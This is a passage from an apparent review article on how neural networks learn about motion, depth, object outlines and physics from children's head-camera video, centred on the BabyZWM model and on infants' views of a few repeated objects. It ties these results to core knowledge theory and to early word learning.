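Suppose a child pushes a mug across a table. The first frame shows what the mug, the hand and the table look like. The few scattered patches from the second frame cannot show all of that again, but one may contain part of the handle, slightly further left. To predict the rest of the second frame, the network has to infer that the whole mug has moved left and the table has not. The patches therefore come to carry the information about movement. In a test on 100 other videos, revealing ten of the 1,024 patches reduced the error on hidden parts of the frame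 by 65% compared with revealing none.

Aw and colleagues get answers from the trained network by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions with and without the change. To find where a point on the mug has moved, they run the network twice, once with a small white spot added at that point in the first frame and once without it. The point's new location is where the two predictions differ most.

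They use the same method to estimate depth, except that the two frames are simultaneous views from a pair of cameras, like those of two eyes. A point that shifts less between the views is further away. BabyZWM had learned from single head cameras, so it had never received such a pair.

To outline an object in a still picture, the researchers move one patch of the picture 25 to 35 pixels and have the network predict the rest of the scene. If the patch lies on a mug, for example, the mug moves with it in the prediction and the table stays put. They repeat this in eight directions and count whatever moves with the patch as the object. They also hold the corners of the picture in place, because otherwise the network might predict the scene as if the camera had moved.

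In the physical reasoning test, the network receives a picture of a hand with one or two objects, together with a patch that shows where the hand will be next, and has to predict what happens to the objects. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what really happened than to the starting picture.

### What the predictor can do

The table compares BabyZWM at two sizes, 170 million and one billion parameters, with other networks. The motion score is the percentage of points located within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over distances from 1 to 16 pixels. The outline score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

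| System | Motion | Depth | Outlines | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM, 170 million | 61.6 | 94.2% | 0.50 | 94% |
| BabyZWM, one billion | 65.0 | 89.3% | 0.50 | 95% |
| ZWM, one billion, 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0 | 96.1% | 0.61 | 100% |
| DINOv3 trained on BabyView | 34.9 | 72.8% | 0.48 | – |
| V-JEPA2 trained on BabyView | 21.5 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 37% |
| Best specialised system given the same input | 62.5 | 100% | 0.62 | – |

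V-JEPA2 is a self-supervised network that predicts the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. The specialised systems were trained on correct answers to each task, so BabyZWM's scores for motion and depth are impressive. Aw and colleagues write that both sizes of BabyZWM exceed 90% for depth, but their table gives 89.3% for the larger one. With only about a hundred test pictures, the difference between the two scores means little.

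BabyZWM's advantage is smaller for outlines. DINOv3, trained on the same children's video and tested by grouping patches with similar features, scored 0.48. When the images were twice as wide and twice as high, it scored 0.52, slightly above BabyZWM. An ordinary self-supervised network can evidently learn about as much as ZWM about object boundaries from a child's video.

The physics test covers short events: whether an object moves as a whole, whether things fall or travel with their support, and whether a push passes from one object to another but not to something out of reach. V-JEPA2 reached 96% after its usual training on internet video but 37% after training on BabyView. V-JEPA2 does not predict pixels, so the team scored it by its features, which makes the comparison with ZWM loose.

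Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age, about 2% of the child's waking time in that period. They report that on most tasks it performed much like the version trained on all the children. This was still true when it was trained on each clip only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within the same day, half-hour or five minutes. This is a stricter test than the usual random order, because networks often lose what they learned earlier when their training data change over time.

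ZWM needs a small amount of video, but it processes nearly as many training samples as a network trained on labelled images. A full run uses 102 million pairs of frames, compared with 115 million image presentations in a common ImageNet schedule.

Aw and colleagues changed the training and the way the network was queried afterwards one at a time, to separate their effects. In one variant, the network received only 10% of both frames. They also replaced the perturbations with a simpler procedure that finds the patches whose features match best.

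| Patches shown in training | Readout | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of first frame, 10% of second | perturb and compare | 61.6 | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| All of first frame, 10% of second | match features | 52.6 | 87.2% | 0.42 |
| 10% of both frames | perturb and compare | 54.2 | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 10% of both frames | match features | 34.4 | 69.5% | 0.38 |

The full combination performs best throughout. Its depth results depend mainly on the training, but the readout matters more for outlines, where showing the whole first frame adds only 0.02. A variant that showed 55% of each frame fell to 0.21 on outlines, perhaps because a network shown so much of both frames can fill the gaps without detecting what moved.

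Aw and colleagues also compared the network with brain recordings. Training on children's video lowered neural predictivity in the higher visual areas by 10.4% for V-JEPA2 and by about 2% for ZWM. However, the resulting scores, 0.96 for V-JEPA2 and 0.97 for the smaller BabyZWM, are both close to the limit that noise in the data allows. As in earlier comparisons, such scores hardly distinguish one learner from another.

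ZWM can follow an object and outline it, but Aw and colleagues did not test whether it groups different cups together as the same kind of object, and they leave named categories to later work. They also did not test object permanence, the expectation that a hidden thing still exists, because the network processes two frames at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. Its abilities are closer to those described in core knowledge theory than to those ImageNet measures.

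### How small the innate part could be

Based on this, Aw and colleagues propose that infants have an innate "small, fixed scaffold" of architecture, learning rule and readout procedures, and that experience supplies the rest. The procedures are short, so they would be easy to encode in a genome. On this view, evolution need not provide any stored knowledge of objects.

The network's results support part of this claim. Its weights start out random and it receives no labels, so what it learned about mugs and hands can only have come from the video. According to strong versions of core knowledge theory, infants' experience is too noisy for them to learn such things from it. The network's learning from 132 hours of blurred footage from one child is evidence against that view.

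The readouts are harder to classify. People designed them, down to the size of the white spot and the number of directions in which a patch moves, and each relies on a fact about the world. The procedure for outlines works because the parts of an object move together, which the four-month-olds who watched a rod behind a block seemed to assume. The procedure for depth works because near things shift more than far things between two viewpoints. A defender of core knowledge could reasonably say that an infant born with these procedures has inherited some of the disputed expectations, in the form of methods for extracting information.

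Aw and colleagues answer that every network needs instructions for a task, and that matching features is an instruction too. They distinguish an instruction from an example, since telling someone how to find an object's edge does not show them any edges. This argument makes the comparison between networks fairer, but it does not show that infants inherit the instructions. They offer no evidence of a brain circuit that works this way, and they allow that children might learn the instructions during development instead. If a search program could discover the instructions from the video alone, the innate part would shrink to an architecture and a learning rule; otherwise, the instructions would contribute more than the word "scaffold" suggests.

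The researchers had to fix the corners of the picture to signal to the network that the camera was still. An infant's brain doesn't need this artificial signal, because it can use its balance organs and its own commands to the muscles to tell whether its head is moving.

The order in which abilities appeared during training is a prediction that can be tested in infants. Depth perception appeared after 5% of the training, and outlining objects in still pictures after about 70%. Infants and people who gain sight late also seem to group parts by movement before they can group them in still scenes. But Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is, and nobody has yet given infants and networks matching tests.

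### A few objects seen many times

Networks have so far not learned more from children's head-camera video than from other video, so there is no sign that a child's experience is especially good training material. ZWM did better when trained on 7,000 hours of varied video than on BabyView. In Orhan and Lake's tests, training on 200 hours of short YouTube clips gave 74.5% of ImageNet performance, slightly more than training on any child's footage, and training on video from adults' head cameras gave 65.6%. These differences are small compared with the variation between tasks.

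Infants nevertheless learn categories from very little variety. In a diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis found that most of her one-year-old son's experience with things the family called "duck" involved three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* measures how typical this is, using the mealtime recordings from 14 infants that Clerkin and Smith had analysed. For eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, coders noted which individual object appeared in each of 11,549 images.

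On average, the most frequently seen object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the top three accounted for 78%. The top object's share ranged from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables. An infant's views of a category are therefore mostly of a few objects, whereas ImageNet contains hundreds of different examples of each category and rarely includes the same one twice.

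A single cup looks different when it is upright, upside down in the sink or half hidden behind a bowl. The researchers measured how similar the images in each category were to one another by comparing the colours of whole scenes, then linked the most similar tenth of all pairs. The images formed tight clusters with bridges between them, a pattern the researchers call "lumpy". About 20% of the images had no close match, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the category labels and 43% when they shuffled them in half-minute blocks.

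A learner might use the close matches to learn that a cup stays the same through small changes, and the bridges to connect one cluster, by small steps, to a very different view or to another cup. Networks given limited training on small artificial sets with the same mixture of high and low similarity learned to recognise new examples. These sets isolate the structure but do not reproduce an infant's experience. A similarity measure based on the colours of whole scenes may also partly reflect the kitchen instead of the cup.

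Ordinary self-supervised training may fail to use this advantage. DINO treated each frame of SAYCam as a separate picture, so nothing in its training linked two views of the same cup a second apart. It also processed the whole frame, whereas an infant looking at the cup sees it sharply and the rest of the kitchen much less clearly, which would reduce the dependence on backgrounds that Orhan and Lake found. This explanation fits the earlier finding that toddlers' choices of where to look help a learner without labels, and the gains from learning across neighbouring frames.

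*Objects Before Words* (2026) applies a system with a built-in object-first bias, BabyMind, to the task that Vong and colleagues set. BabyMind first picks out regions that might be objects and follows them through the few seconds around an utterance. It then matches the words to the tracked objects instead of the whole frame. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on a 15-category version of the test with S's own surroundings.

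The gain is modest for a bias that some theories of development treat as essential. The test may understate the benefit, since a network can often choose correctly among S's familiar scenes by recognising the room. A separate program also supplies BabyMind's candidate regions in advance, so BabyMind does not show where an infant would get them. ZWM suggests one source, because it learned to outline objects from the same kind of video without words. Nobody has yet combined the two to test whether outlines learned from one child's footage would help a network learn that child's first words.
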